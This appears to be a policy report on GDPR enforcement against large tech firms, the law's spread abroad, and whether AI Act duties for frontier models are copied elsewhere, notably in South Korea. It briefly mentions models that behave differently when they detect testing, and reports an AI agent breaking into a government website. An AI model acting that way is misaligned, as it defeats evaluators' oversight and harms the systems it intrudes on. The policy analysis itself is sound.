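Meta gave up less than Datatilsynet might have hoped. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) lists the company's consent alternatives among its examples of "partial compliance", meaning changes that satisfy the letter of a law while preserving the business model it was meant to disrupt. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because making users either consent or pay broke another EU law, the Digital Markets Act.

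Between 14 August and 3 November, the Norwegian fine could have reached NOK 82 million, or about $8 million. Meta took in that much roughly every half hour in 2023, when its revenue was about $135 billion. The referral put much more of Meta's business at risk because it extended the ban from Norway to the whole EEA.

In June 2024 Norway's privacy appeals board, Personvernnemnda, annulled Meta's fine because Norwegian law allowed daily fines only in cases that did not cross borders, according to the board's annual report, *Årsmelding 2024* (2025). The board awarded Meta's Irish and Norwegian companies about NOK 1.9 million each in legal costs. The EEA-wide ban did not depend on the fine and remained in place.

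### Grindr changed long before it lost

In January 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council complained that the dating app Grindr was sharing personal data with advertisers. Simply using Grindr can reveal something about a person's sexual orientation, which the GDPR gives special protection. Grindr was an American company without a European headquarters, so it had no lead authority and Datatilsynet could decide the case itself.

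Datatilsynet first proposed fining Grindr NOK 100 million, about a tenth of the company's turnover according to DLA Piper's *Datatilsynet med varsel om overtredelsesgebyr til Grindr*. The regulator reduced the fine to NOK 65 million in December 2021. Grindr lost before the appeals board, the Oslo District Court and the Court of Appeal. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Grindr loses appeal* (2025) reports that the last ruling came on 21 October 2025, nearly six years after the complaint.

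Grindr's unlawful data sharing ended on 7 April 2020, according to PPC Land's *Norwegian court upholds €6.5M Grindr fine for data sharing violations* (2025). Grindr introduced a new way of asking for consent that month, about twenty months before Norway's fine. The fine therefore cannot have prompted this change, though the complaint, the publicity or the prospect of a fine may have. The fine may still deter other companies, but in 2025 the Norwegian Consumer Council continued to call on the advertising industry to make fundamental changes.

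### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy has about ten times Norway's population, but its data-protection authority, the Garante, also acted alone. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order against OpenAI's processing of Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the order, and the service returned at the end of the month.

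Within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of having one's data used for training, and an age-verification system, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Some of this applied outside Italy. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* describes the new training opt-out as a form for EU citizens. The Italian case is better evidence of leverage than the Meta case because OpenAI made the changes to meet one regulator's conditions, with no earlier European ruling against it.

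After another year and a half of ordinary proceedings, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered a six-month public information campaign. A Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could investigate it. In February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as its European establishment. Under a 2019 EDPB opinion, a case still open at that point has to move to the new lead authority.

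The Garante argued that its case concerned breaches that had already ended, but the court refused to make jurisdiction depend on the kind of breach. The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Garante's decision had been the only final one in Europe on ChatGPT's launch, as the Cross-Border Data Forum points out, so no penalty for the launch remains.

#### Ireland's advantage

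Ireland's data-protection authority has had more effect on how AI companies train their models than almost any other European regulator. It has 175 staff, according to PPC Land, and Ireland has about as many people as Norway. In June 2024 the authority persuaded Meta to pause plans to train language models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the authority went to the High Court to stop X from using EU users' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

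Neither case needed a fine. Ireland could act because both companies had put their European headquarters there. Ireland is also small, so a small population is evidently not what holds Norway back.

### The usual pace of enforcement

The cases above went at least partly well, but other enforcement has been slow or limited. In January 2025, the EU's General Court ruled against the Irish authority in a dispute over a complaint about Meta's use of sensitive data. The complaint dated from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The campaign group noyb says that companies have paid only 0.6% of the Irish authority's fines against large firms, with billions still under appeal. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines totalling €47,000.

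Luxembourg, which has a much smaller population than Norway, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over targeted advertising. Its Administrative Court largely accepted that Amazon had broken the rules, but annulled the fine in March 2026 because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

A new EU regulation should reduce some of the delay. It applies in the EU from 2 April 2027, and Norway wants to apply it from the same day, according to the Norwegian justice ministry's consultation paper *Forslag til endringer i personopplysningsloven* (Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet, 2026). The lead authority will have 15 months to produce a draft decision and can extend this by 12 months in complex cases. If it misses the extended deadline, another authority that has warned of the need to act can impose temporary measures in its own country. The law will then presume that the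 conditions for an urgent decision by the EDPB are met.

This would make it easier to repeat what Datatilsynet did when Ireland failed to answer in time. Still, 27 months is longer than developers usually keep a frontier model as their flagship. Datatilsynet is also an affected authority in about 370 to 400 new cross-border cases a year, so it could pursue only a few of them this way.

### Would the same approach work under the AI Act?

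Four things helped Datatilsynet against Meta. The table sets them against the AI Act's rules on frontier models.

| What helped | Norway against Meta | Frontier models under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty already in force | Yes, and the EDPB had already ruled on it | Yes in the EU, not yet in Norway |
| Power to act alone in an emergency | Yes, for up to three months | No, only the Commission can act |
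| A board that can bind the lead regulator | Yes, the EDPB | No, the AI Board only advises |
| A company unwilling to leave the market | Yes | Probably for the EU, doubtful for Norway alone |

Incorporating the Act would create the missing duty in Norway, but a breach would be harder to prove than Meta's was. Datatilsynet was able to cite a decision that contract was the wrong legal basis for Meta's advertising. An authority that accused a frontier developer of inadequate testing would have to show what adequate testing was for a new model, often by reference to risk tiers that the developer had written.

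The Act has an urgency procedure for AI systems that resembles the GDPR's. Under Article 79, a national authority can restrict a dangerous system on its own market if the company fails to fix it. The authority must tell the Commission and the other states, and if nobody objects within three months, the other authorities must take suitable measures too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides. Once the Act applied in Norway, a Norwegian authority might use this procedure to start a Europe-wide restriction on another company's recruitment tool.

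Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, got from a national order to an EEA-wide ban in slightly less than four months. No such route exists for frontier models, or for most systems that developers build on their own models. For those systems, the AI Office can take four months just to answer a national authority's request.

The lack of a binding board matters most when the central regulator hesitates, and Zenner and Koomen give reasons to worry that the Commission will. They report that it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats, and that its president personally directed the delay of a fine on Google in early 2026. They also suspect that it sometimes holds back before anyone has applied pressure. Those cases concerned competition and platform rules, but the Commission also enforces the duties on frontier developers.

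#### When the company can simply leave

Meta stayed in Norway throughout, and OpenAI returned to Italy after about a month. Both could comply by changing the service around the product, with additions such as a consent screen, an opt-out form or an age check. These changes are fairly cheap, whereas an extra three months of safety testing before a model's release costs far more. A developer that objected to the testing could launch elsewhere on schedule and delay the European release.

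In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It released them elsewhere. The decision may have given Europeans some privacy, but it did not make the models any harder to misuse.

Italy's continuing ban on the Chinese AI service DeepSeek has a similar limit. The Garante acted because the company did not engage with the GDPR's requirements, and the ban has largely kept the service out of the Italian market. That may protect Italians' data, but it gives DeepSeek no reason to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

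### What data-protection law can still do about AI

Norway can use the GDPR against a frontier developer without waiting for the AI Act. The Rome judgment concerned a final decision that the Garante took after Ireland had become the lead authority, and it left the GDPR's urgency procedure in place. Suppose a chatbot exposed thousands of Norwegian patients' conversations and the developer did not fix the fault. Datatilsynet could use that procedure to restrict the processing in Norway for up to three months and ask the EDPB for a final measure across the EEA, wherever the developer had its European headquarters.

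The GDPR also covers the use of personal data in training, false statements about real people and the protection of children's data. An EDPB opinion of December 2024 accepts that authorities could, where proportionate, order a developer to delete a model it trained on unlawfully processed data. No European authority has yet taken a frontier model off the market this way, and a court would examine such an order closely.

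Norway could strengthen its own procedure with little effort if parliament amended the data-protection act to let Datatilsynet attach daily fines to an urgent ban. Personvernnemnda raised the question with the justice ministry in October 2024, but the ministry's 2026 proposal for amending the act would not add this power. The fines should depend on the company's turnover, since NOK 1 million a day is very little for a company of Meta's size.

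None of this helps much with the most serious risks from frontier models. A model can give someone instructions for making a pathogen, or find a weakness in a power grid's software, without meaningfully processing personal data. The GDPR does not require a developer to check whether its model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. If an intruder used a model to break into a Norwegian hospital, the hospital would be accountable for the security of its patient records, but Datatilsynet would have no general right to see the developer's cyberattack tests.

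A regulator that tried to use a privacy breach to force a safety test would probably lose in court, because the remedy has to fit the breach. The developer could also end the case by fixing the privacy problem.

Theft of a model's weights is a partial exception, because the GDPR requires a developer to protect its users' conversations, and some of the same access controls and monitoring may also protect the weights. Datatilsynet could demand better security after a breach of those conversations. If a thief took only the weights, Datatilsynet would first have to show that they contained personal data.

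## What did the GDPR's spread achieve in countries that copied it?

Norway applies the GDPR because the EEA Agreement requires it to. Dozens of countries outside the EEA have copied large parts of the law without being obliged to. Their residents gained legal rights and, where the government also set up a working regulator, a way to enforce them against foreign technology companies. The GDPR itself did much less for people outside Europe, because most large American websites reserved its protections for Europeans.

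### How many countries have a GDPR-like law?

Graham Greenleaf, a law professor in Australia, has been counting national data-privacy laws since 2011, when 76 countries had one. By March 2025 he had counted 172 countries (Greenleaf 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). An average of 5.4 countries a year have adopted such laws since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year since Sweden passed the first one in 1973.

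The IAPP, the privacy profession's association, has a higher figure. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* reports that 179 of 240 jurisdictions have a data-protection framework, covering about 80% of the world's population. The United Nations has only 193 members, so the IAPP's list must include many territories that are not members. An earlier edition, described in Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, had a much lower total. The increase probably comes mostly from the IAPP listing more jurisdictions, since Greenleaf's rate would add only five or six laws a year.

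Both totals include laws older than the GDPR, such as Australia's main privacy law from 1988 and Canada's from 2000, so neither is a count of GDPR copies. The best available figure for the GDPR's influence is one that Greenleaf gave the news agency MLex in 2023. Swift's *The GDPR at five* reported that Greenleaf found "up to 67 countries outside Europe showing significant GDPR influence", or about a third of the UN's members. A law can show such influence by adopting some of the GDPR's concepts, such as the right to move one's data to another service. Greenleaf added that the parts countries copy vary widely.

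An interactive map by CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, shows how much data-protection laws vary between countries. New Zealand's 2020 law has no right to data portability and no right to object to processing. India's 2023 law gives the government broad exemptions. Moldova's law applies only to private bodies. All three would be included in a count of countries with data-protection laws, but a resident who wanted to challenge a government database would have very different rights in each.

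Countries also have to keep a copied law up to date. *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones. The European Commission has proposed significant changes to the GDPR, so countries that copied it will have to decide whether to follow.

### Why governments copied the GDPR

*From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023), a study of China's data-protection law, summarises three reasons why countries copy the GDPR, taken from Anu Bradford's work on the Brussels effect. Governments want personal data to flow freely from the EU. International companies already follow the GDPR, so a domestic version costs them little. The GDPR also has the prestige of a "gold standard".

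Exporters care most about the flow of data. A European company can send personal data freely to a country with an adequacy decision, the Commission's finding that the country protects the data well enough. For other countries, the company usually needs special contract terms or another safeguard. A call centre in Seoul that handles European customers' records would much rather have one decision covering the whole country than negotiate these terms with every client. Companies like this have a reason to lobby their own government for stricter privacy law, which is unusual for businesses.

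Brazil's law had more varied origins. Swift describes years of contact between Latin American legal scholars and their counterparts in Spain and Portugal, so the GDPR's ideas were familiar. In 2018 the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, made privacy a political issue just as the GDPR took effect. Brazil's outgoing president supported the bill, but an election was approaching. Rafael Zanatta, director of the think tank Data Privacy Brasil, partly credits the law's passage to Brazil's elimination by Belgium from that summer's football World Cup. He believes a Brazilian victory would have brought a national holiday and no vote in Congress.

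Brazil did not receive an adequacy decision until January 2026, according to Recording Law's *World Data Privacy Laws*. The prospect of adequacy may have helped the bill in 2018, but Brazilian exporters then waited more than seven years for the decision.

Some of these countries would probably have passed a privacy law anyway. In 1992, long before the GDPR, the political scientist Colin Bennett listed several reasons why privacy laws were converging, including shared technical problems, international networks of experts, imitation, and pressure from other states. The GDPR's influence is easier to see in the wording of the new laws than in the decision to legislate. Greenleaf's survey for 2022, *Now 157 Countries*, found that influence in most of the twelve laws passed over the previous year.

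### How South Korea got an adequacy decision

South Korea passed its Personal Information Protection Act in 2011 and created a commission to oversee it. By the time it began adequacy talks with the EU in 2017, it already had a fairly strict law. The main difficulty was that ministries still held many of the enforcement powers, while the EU expects an independent regulator to have them. The process went roughly as follows:

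1. The European Commission examined South Korea's privacy law, its regulator and the government's own access to personal data. The standard is "essentially equivalent" protection, so the law did not have to match the GDPR clause by clause.
2. In 2020 South Korea amended the Act and moved the ministries' data-protection powers to the Personal Information Protection Commission.
3. The Korean regulator issued binding extra rules for data arriving from the EU, for example on what companies must tell people and when they can pass the data on to another country.
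4. The European Commission published a draft decision in June 2021. The European Data Protection Board gave an opinion, and a committee of officials from the member states approved the draft.
5. The European Commission adopted the decision in December 2021. It must review the decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it.

South Korea had no vote at any of these stages, although it could have withdrawn. To satisfy the European Commission, it changed which part of its government enforces privacy law, a much larger concession than adding a clause about consent. The change also benefited Koreans whose data never left the country, because their regulator became more independent and powerful.

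An adequacy decision does not always lead a country to modernize its law. Argentina received its decision in 2003, and CEPA notes that it still relies on a law from 2000 that lacks the GDPR's requirement for impact assessments. Reform bills have not passed. Once a country has free data flows, its exporters have less reason to press for further changes unless they think the Commission might withdraw the decision.

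The EEA EFTA states (Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) also apply the Commission's judgements of other countries' data protection laws, as well as the GDPR itself. For example, on 30 April 2026 the EEA Joint Committee (2026) adopted the Commission's December 2025 amendment to the adequacy decision for the United Kingdom.

### Many copied laws had no regulator

A parliament can copy a statute in a few months, but a regulator needs a budget, staff and legal powers. The table uses CEPA's country notes, with Simpson's more recent information for India and Indonesia.

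| Country | Law passed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2018 | In effect from 2020, fully enforceable from 2021 |
| Uganda | 2019 | Unclear penalties weakened the regulator |
| Egypt | 2020 | Very little implementation, and no regulator |
| Zambia | 2021 | No fines and no independent regulator |
| Indonesia | 2022 | No regulator by mid-2025, though the government has since introduced one |
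| India | 2023 | Implementing rules followed about two years later |

From 2020, Egyptian law gave people detailed rights over their personal data, but there was no regulator to complain to if a foreign app ignored those rights. Egypt and South Korea count equally in tallies of national data protection laws, so those tallies are a poor guide to what copying the GDPR achieved.

The countries that did set up regulators have used them against large foreign companies. Cullen International (2026) compares 14 jurisdictions, including Brazil, Kenya and South Korea, and finds that enforcement cases often involve Google, Meta or TikTok. All 14 jurisdictions except the United States have a comprehensive national law, and all of those laws are written to cover companies based abroad.

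South Korea has imposed some of the larger penalties. In September 2022 its regulator fined Google about 69 billion won and Meta about 31 billion won, together roughly $70 million, for tracking people's online behaviour for advertising without proper consent. Brazil's authority started much more slowly. It issued its first fine in 2023, when it fined a small telemarketing company 14,400 reais, or about $3,000.

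Meta paused AI training on Europeans' posts in June 2024 but went ahead in Brazil. On 2 July Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop or pay 50,000 reais a day. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to object and leave out the data of people under 18.

Brazil's dispute with Meta is good evidence that a copied law can give the country that adopts it leverage. Meta was willing to treat Brazilians differently from Europeans, and changed its plans only after Brazil's own regulator intervened. The daily fine was trivial for Meta, so the threat of a longer ban and bad publicity probably mattered more. The regulator won better notices and a better way to opt out, but Meta could then resume training.

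### Did companies extend the GDPR's protections anyway?

Brazil would have had less to gain if companies had already given everyone the protections the GDPR gives Europeans. Two studies from 2022 tested whether companies had done this, and their results seem to conflict.

#### Small websites briefly used fewer trackers

When someone opens a news site, the browser usually also contacts other companies' servers, for instance to load advertisements or measure traffic, and these companies can collect data about the reader. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted the outside domains each one contacted, about 16 on average.

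The study grouped the sites by where their owners and audiences were, and estimated how much the number of outside domains jumped or fell when the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. The estimates allow for the trends before and after that date. The last column covers only domains that placed a cookie, a small file that can identify the same browser again.

| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | All outside domains | Domains placing cookies |
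|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the test of the Brussels effect, because nothing in the GDPR required those sites to change. They changed only slightly. A typical site contacted about 15 outside domains, so a drop of 2.2% amounts to roughly one site in three removing a single domain.

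The drop also faded. By November 2018, sites in the last group contacted more outside domains than they had just before the GDPR. Their cookie use had returned to its earlier level by October. Cookie use then fell again in all four groups, possibly because Apple and Mozilla had just released browsers that blocked more tracking.

Peukert and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect, since the GDPR may have affected websites everywhere and left no clean comparison group. Website owners outside the EU were also unsure whether the law applied to them, so some may have removed trackers to be safe. Most of the change came from less popular sites, so the result is less informative about companies the size of Google or OpenAI.

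#### Large American sites treated Europeans better

For *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter collected weekly copies of the privacy policies of 693 popular websites between November 2017 and October 2019 to study what the sites promised their users. The policies that American sites showed to Americans grew by about 17% between April and July 2018, which might suggest that Americans had gained many new rights.

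Frankenreiter's study scored the policies of 150 US sites against nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have one's data deleted, and found that the sites mostly had not extended these protections to Americans. By October 2018, 52 sites met most of the requirements for Europeans, but only 10 did so for Americans. The average score was 2.98 for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans. At least 58 sites openly gave Europeans better terms.

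Companies found simple ways to treat European and American users differently. Amazon rewrote its European policies and left the American one alone. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy but limited certain rights to users in the EEA. Google and Facebook adopted new policies worldwide, but Frankenreiter called them outliers in ProMarket. Even Facebook made an exception in practice for facial recognition, which Europeans had to turn on but many Americans had on by default.

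Facebook also moved its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from a contract with its European subsidiary to one with an American company. Some commentators saw this as a way to keep those users' complaints out of reach of European regulators. The move made local privacy laws more valuable in the affected countries.

The study also casts doubt on the usual explanation for the Brussels effect, that running two systems costs too much. If that were the main reason, small sites should have been the most likely to apply one policy to everyone, because they have fewer users over whom to spread the cost of a second system. But among the 70 US sites that strengthened their policies, larger sites were more likely to apply one policy to everyone, as were dating and adult sites, whose users have obvious reasons to care about privacy. The sample is small, but the pattern fits a wish to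 win customers' trust better than a wish to save money.

#### Why the two studies differ

Peukert and colleagues measured what websites' code did, while Frankenreiter measured the rights that companies stated in their policies. A tracker is often part of a page that everyone loads, so removing it for Europeans may remove it for Brazilians too. But a company can easily restrict a right to deletion by adding the words "if you live in the EEA". Frankenreiter acknowledges that his method would miss a drop in trackers that a company never mentioned in its policy.

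The two studies also used different standards for what counts as an effect. Peukert and colleagues compared each site with its own past, so a 2% change counted. Frankenreiter asked whether sites gave Americans the same terms as Europeans, and a small improvement falls well short of that. Of his 150 sites, 44 improved their terms for Americans and 10 made them worse. Together, the studies suggest that the GDPR had some effect outside its legal reach, but a much smaller one than within it.

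*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared 525 popular websites as they appeared from different countries. Visits from Germany and Spain led to about half as many connections to trackers as visits from outside the EU. Only 28% of the sites showed a cookie banner in every country. The study calls the result for many global sites a "Brussels shield", because the law protects people in the EU but does little for anyone else.

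The case against Meta is one encouraging example, but none of this evidence measures what a copied law adds. Measuring that would require a study of how companies treated Brazilians before and after Brazil's law took effect, ideally with a similar country that had not legislated as a comparison.

### Which lessons apply to frontier AI?

The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision. If South Korea copied the Act word for word, a Korean developer selling a frontier model in the EU would still have to send its safety report to the AI Office. The Act lets the EU recognise foreign bodies that check high-risk systems if it has an agreement with their country, but this doesn't apply to frontier models. Exporters therefore have far less reason to ask their governments to copy the Act than they had with the GDPR.

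Countries still have other reasons to copy the EU's AI Act. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted that countries would adopt parts of it because it offered a ready template and because companies serving the EU would already comply. They thought this especially likely in countries that trade heavily with the EU, where conflicting rules for high-risk products would hinder trade. That concern is a stronger reason to copy the rules on medical devices or recruitment software than the duties on frontier developers.

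Safety testing is also harder to confine to one country than privacy rights are, because Europeans and Brazilians typically use the same model. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that developers of general-purpose models might build some EU requirements into their models everywhere, so that products built on them would comply by default. If they are right, copying the EU's testing requirements would change little in Brazil.

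A copied law is more useful where a developer can treat countries differently. The developer could launch a model in Brazil before completing the EU's assessment, or send incident reports only to EU regulators. Brazil's experience with Meta suggests that a determined regulator can end such unequal treatment. But Meta's privacy notices were public, and unequal treatment may be harder to detect in safety testing, much of which is not.

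Copying the EU's rules could also help preserve good practice if the EU later weakened them. Sites outside the GDPR's reach cut back on trackers for only a few months, which suggests voluntary restraint may not last without a law. That law would need a working regulator from the start. Brazil took three years to make its privacy law fully enforceable, and Indonesia took at least that long to set up a privacy authority. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. A government that wants to copy the EU's duties for frontier developers should set up the regulator first and give it the right to see the safety reports that developers already send to the EU's AI Office.

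## Do countries that copy the AI Act reach frontier developers?

Of the countries that have borrowed from the AI Act, only South Korea seems to have safety duties for frontier developers in force. When those duties took effect in January 2026, the South Korean government believed that no model in the world met the conditions for them. Other countries' versions mostly govern how companies use AI. Countries may also not need to copy the Act to get models tested for safety, because a developer that tests a model for the EU usually sells the same model in South Korea and Brazil.

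### What the copies contain

The table covers four countries that borrowed from the EU, one that has announced its own law, and two that decided against copying.

| Country | What it took from the EU | Duties for the most capable models | Threshold | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Extra duties for sensitive uses, labels on AI content | Yes | 10^26 FLOP and two further conditions | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Grace period of at least a year |
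| Vietnam | Risk tiers, checks on high-risk systems | No separate category | None | Left to later decrees | Grace periods for most existing systems until March or September 2027 |
| Kazakhstan | Risk tiers, some bans, labels | None | None | Administrative fines | No known case against a frontier developer |
| Brazil (bill) | Risk tiers, bans, rules on general-purpose AI | Yes, in the Senate's text | No computation figure | 2% of turnover in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per breach | None, since it is still a bill |
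| Australia (plan) | Not a copy, though some duties are similar | Yes | Undecided | Undecided | None |
| Switzerland | Chose not to copy | None | None | None | None |
| Japan | Chose not to copy | None, only a general duty to cooperate | None | None | Guidance and requests for information |

Vietnam's law is probably the closest copy in force. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says the law took many of its concepts from the AI Act, and IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls it a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". But Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026) points to many discrepancies with the EU text and to vague passages that the government still has to clarify.

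Providers of high-risk systems in Vietnam must pass a conformity assessment, register in a national database and set up incident reporting, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam's AI Law*. Foreign providers must also appoint a local representative. These duties would apply to an American company selling diagnostic software to a hospital in Hanoi. But they depend on what the software does, and would not require the developer of the underlying model to test that model for dangerous capabilities.

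That could change, because much of the law's detail is still to come in decrees, as The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* notes. In the official translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law covers research and development as well as use, so the government may have room to add duties for frontier developers.

Brazil's bill would go further. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 would require the developer of a general-purpose model to assess whether the model carries systemic risk and, if so, to test it and document the results before release. The Chamber of Deputies must also approve the bill.

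Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and adjust individual laws where needed. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and asks companies to cooperate with the government, but sets no fines.

Australia's plan, announced in November 2026, is the one aimed most directly at frontier developers. The Korean journalist 김 (2026) reports in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* that it would require independent assessments and incident reports from frontier companies that want to do business in Australia, and would create a dedicated regulator. The government said that OpenAI had told it in September about an AI agent breaking into a government website, but judged that OpenAI had not disclosed enough at the time. The plan's criteria and timetable have not been decided.

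### Which models does South Korea's law cover?

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) reports that officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first, although the EU's had applied since August 2025. The Act also covers "high-impact" uses, including drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loans, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

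The frontier duties apply only to a system that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, uses state-of-the-art technology, and could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

South Korea's computation threshold is ten times the EU's. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that it reflects an American national security memorandum. South Korea thus took the general idea of risk-based regulation from the EU, but took the threshold that determines who is covered from the United States.

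Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, shows how much difference this makes. Its list, which runs to about mid-2025, contains 33 models that it believes passed the EU's threshold. It gives a computation estimate for 25 of them, and only two of those exceed South Korea's threshold:

- xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, an estimate that Epoch AI labels high-precision.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI calls this figure speculative and considers anything from 0.5 to 2 × 10^26 plausible, so the model may fall below the line.

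The Korean government said in September 2025 that no model anywhere met the computation standard, though it expected some would soon. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate for Grok-3, which xAI had released that February. In January 2026 the government said that no model met all the criteria. That claim is easier to defend, because newer models had overtaken Grok-3 by then and it arguably no longer counted as state of the art.

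That argument doesn't work for the newest models. Developers have kept adding hardware, and at least one of the leading models of late 2026 very likely passed 10^26 FLOP. The two other conditions still leave plenty of room for dispute because neither includes a numerical threshold.

### What must a covered developer do?

Suppose a Californian developer accepts that its new model meets all three conditions. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes what the law, its decree and the ministry's guidelines then expect:

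1. The developer identifies risks such as misuse and security weaknesses, using research, past incidents and adversarial testing.
2. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams assesses those risks and updates the assessment every quarter.
3. The developer reduces the risks in order of severity and likelihood, with stricter approval for the more serious ones, and then repeats the assessment.
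4. A dedicated team watches for safety incidents. It reports any incident to the science ministry within 24 hours and sends follow-up reports within 7 and 15 days.
5. The developer files documents on all this within three months of determining that the model meets the criteria, and again within a month if a modification increases the risk.

Much of this detail comes from legally non-binding guidelines. The content overlaps heavily with the EU's safety code, but signatories of that code send their safety reports to the AI Office before release. South Korea's deadline is counted from when a model is found to meet the criteria, so the documents could arrive weeks after the model goes on sale, and a dispute over the criteria would delay them further. South Korea's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than any in the EU code, where the shortest is two days.

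#### Enforcement has hardly begun

The ministry can order a company to correct a breach and fine it up to 30 million won for ignoring the order. The corresponding EU maximum is at least €15 million, several hundred times higher. During the grace period, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. It can still issue corrective orders.

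Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticized the law's weak penalties before it took effect. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, called the law's computation threshold blunt and its reporting duties process-heavy. Both criticisms can be right, since the law may require a lot of paperwork from companies while giving the regulator little power to punish them.

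Funding is also limited. The science ministry plans to spend less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on AI safety and trust in 2027, compared with more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The safety budget could pay for a capable team of evaluators, but only if the ministry spends a substantial share of it on frontier models.

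#### Has any foreign developer changed anything?

There is no public evidence that a foreign developer has tested a model differently, delayed a release or improved its security because of the Korean law. The most likely changes are in labelling and local representation. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a representative if it has at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in annual revenue, 10 billion won in AI revenue, or a million daily users in South Korea. This gives the ministry a contact, which is useful in an emergency.

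Anthropic opened a Seoul office in June 2026. Its head of international business, Chris Ciauri, said that South Korea was one of the world's fastest-growing markets (이, 2026, *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동*). A company with an office in the country doesn't need a separate representative, but a company is unlikely to hire a sales team for that reason.

US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had a more visible effect that month. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a senior official on South Korea's presidential AI council, warned in August that such controls could return at any time. A government worried about losing access to frontier models is in a weak position to threaten their developers with a ban.

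Korean lawmakers have noticed the gap. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, they introduced nine bills to amend the Act (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the Act, which officials had presented as a world first seven months earlier, has no adequate safety regime for such models.

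### When do companies apply EU rules everywhere?

If developers already follow the EU's rules worldwide, South Korea's weak enforcement matters less. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung described the conditions under which companies would do this. The AI Act did not yet contain any duties for general-purpose models, though they noted that legislators might add some.

Their analysis starts with a company that has already decided to build a version of its product for the EU. It can sell that version everywhere or keep a second, non-compliant version for other markets. The company has a reason to sell one version everywhere if the extra cost of building and maintaining the second version (*D*) is greater than the profit it would lose by selling the EU version elsewhere (*L*).

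*D* is high when a rule requires what Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", a change to a basic feature early in development. The company must then maintain two sets of technology. *D* is low when the change is a setting that engineers can switch on for individual countries. *L* depends on how much the rule hurts the product or the business behind it.

They expected EU rules to spread in this way for medical devices and some systems that manage workers, and for requirements such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They thought credit scoring rules were less likely to spread because credit scoring markets are more regional. They also guessed that much of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), then about to become law, would have little effect abroad because of the costs of differentiation.

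#### The Digital Markets Act test

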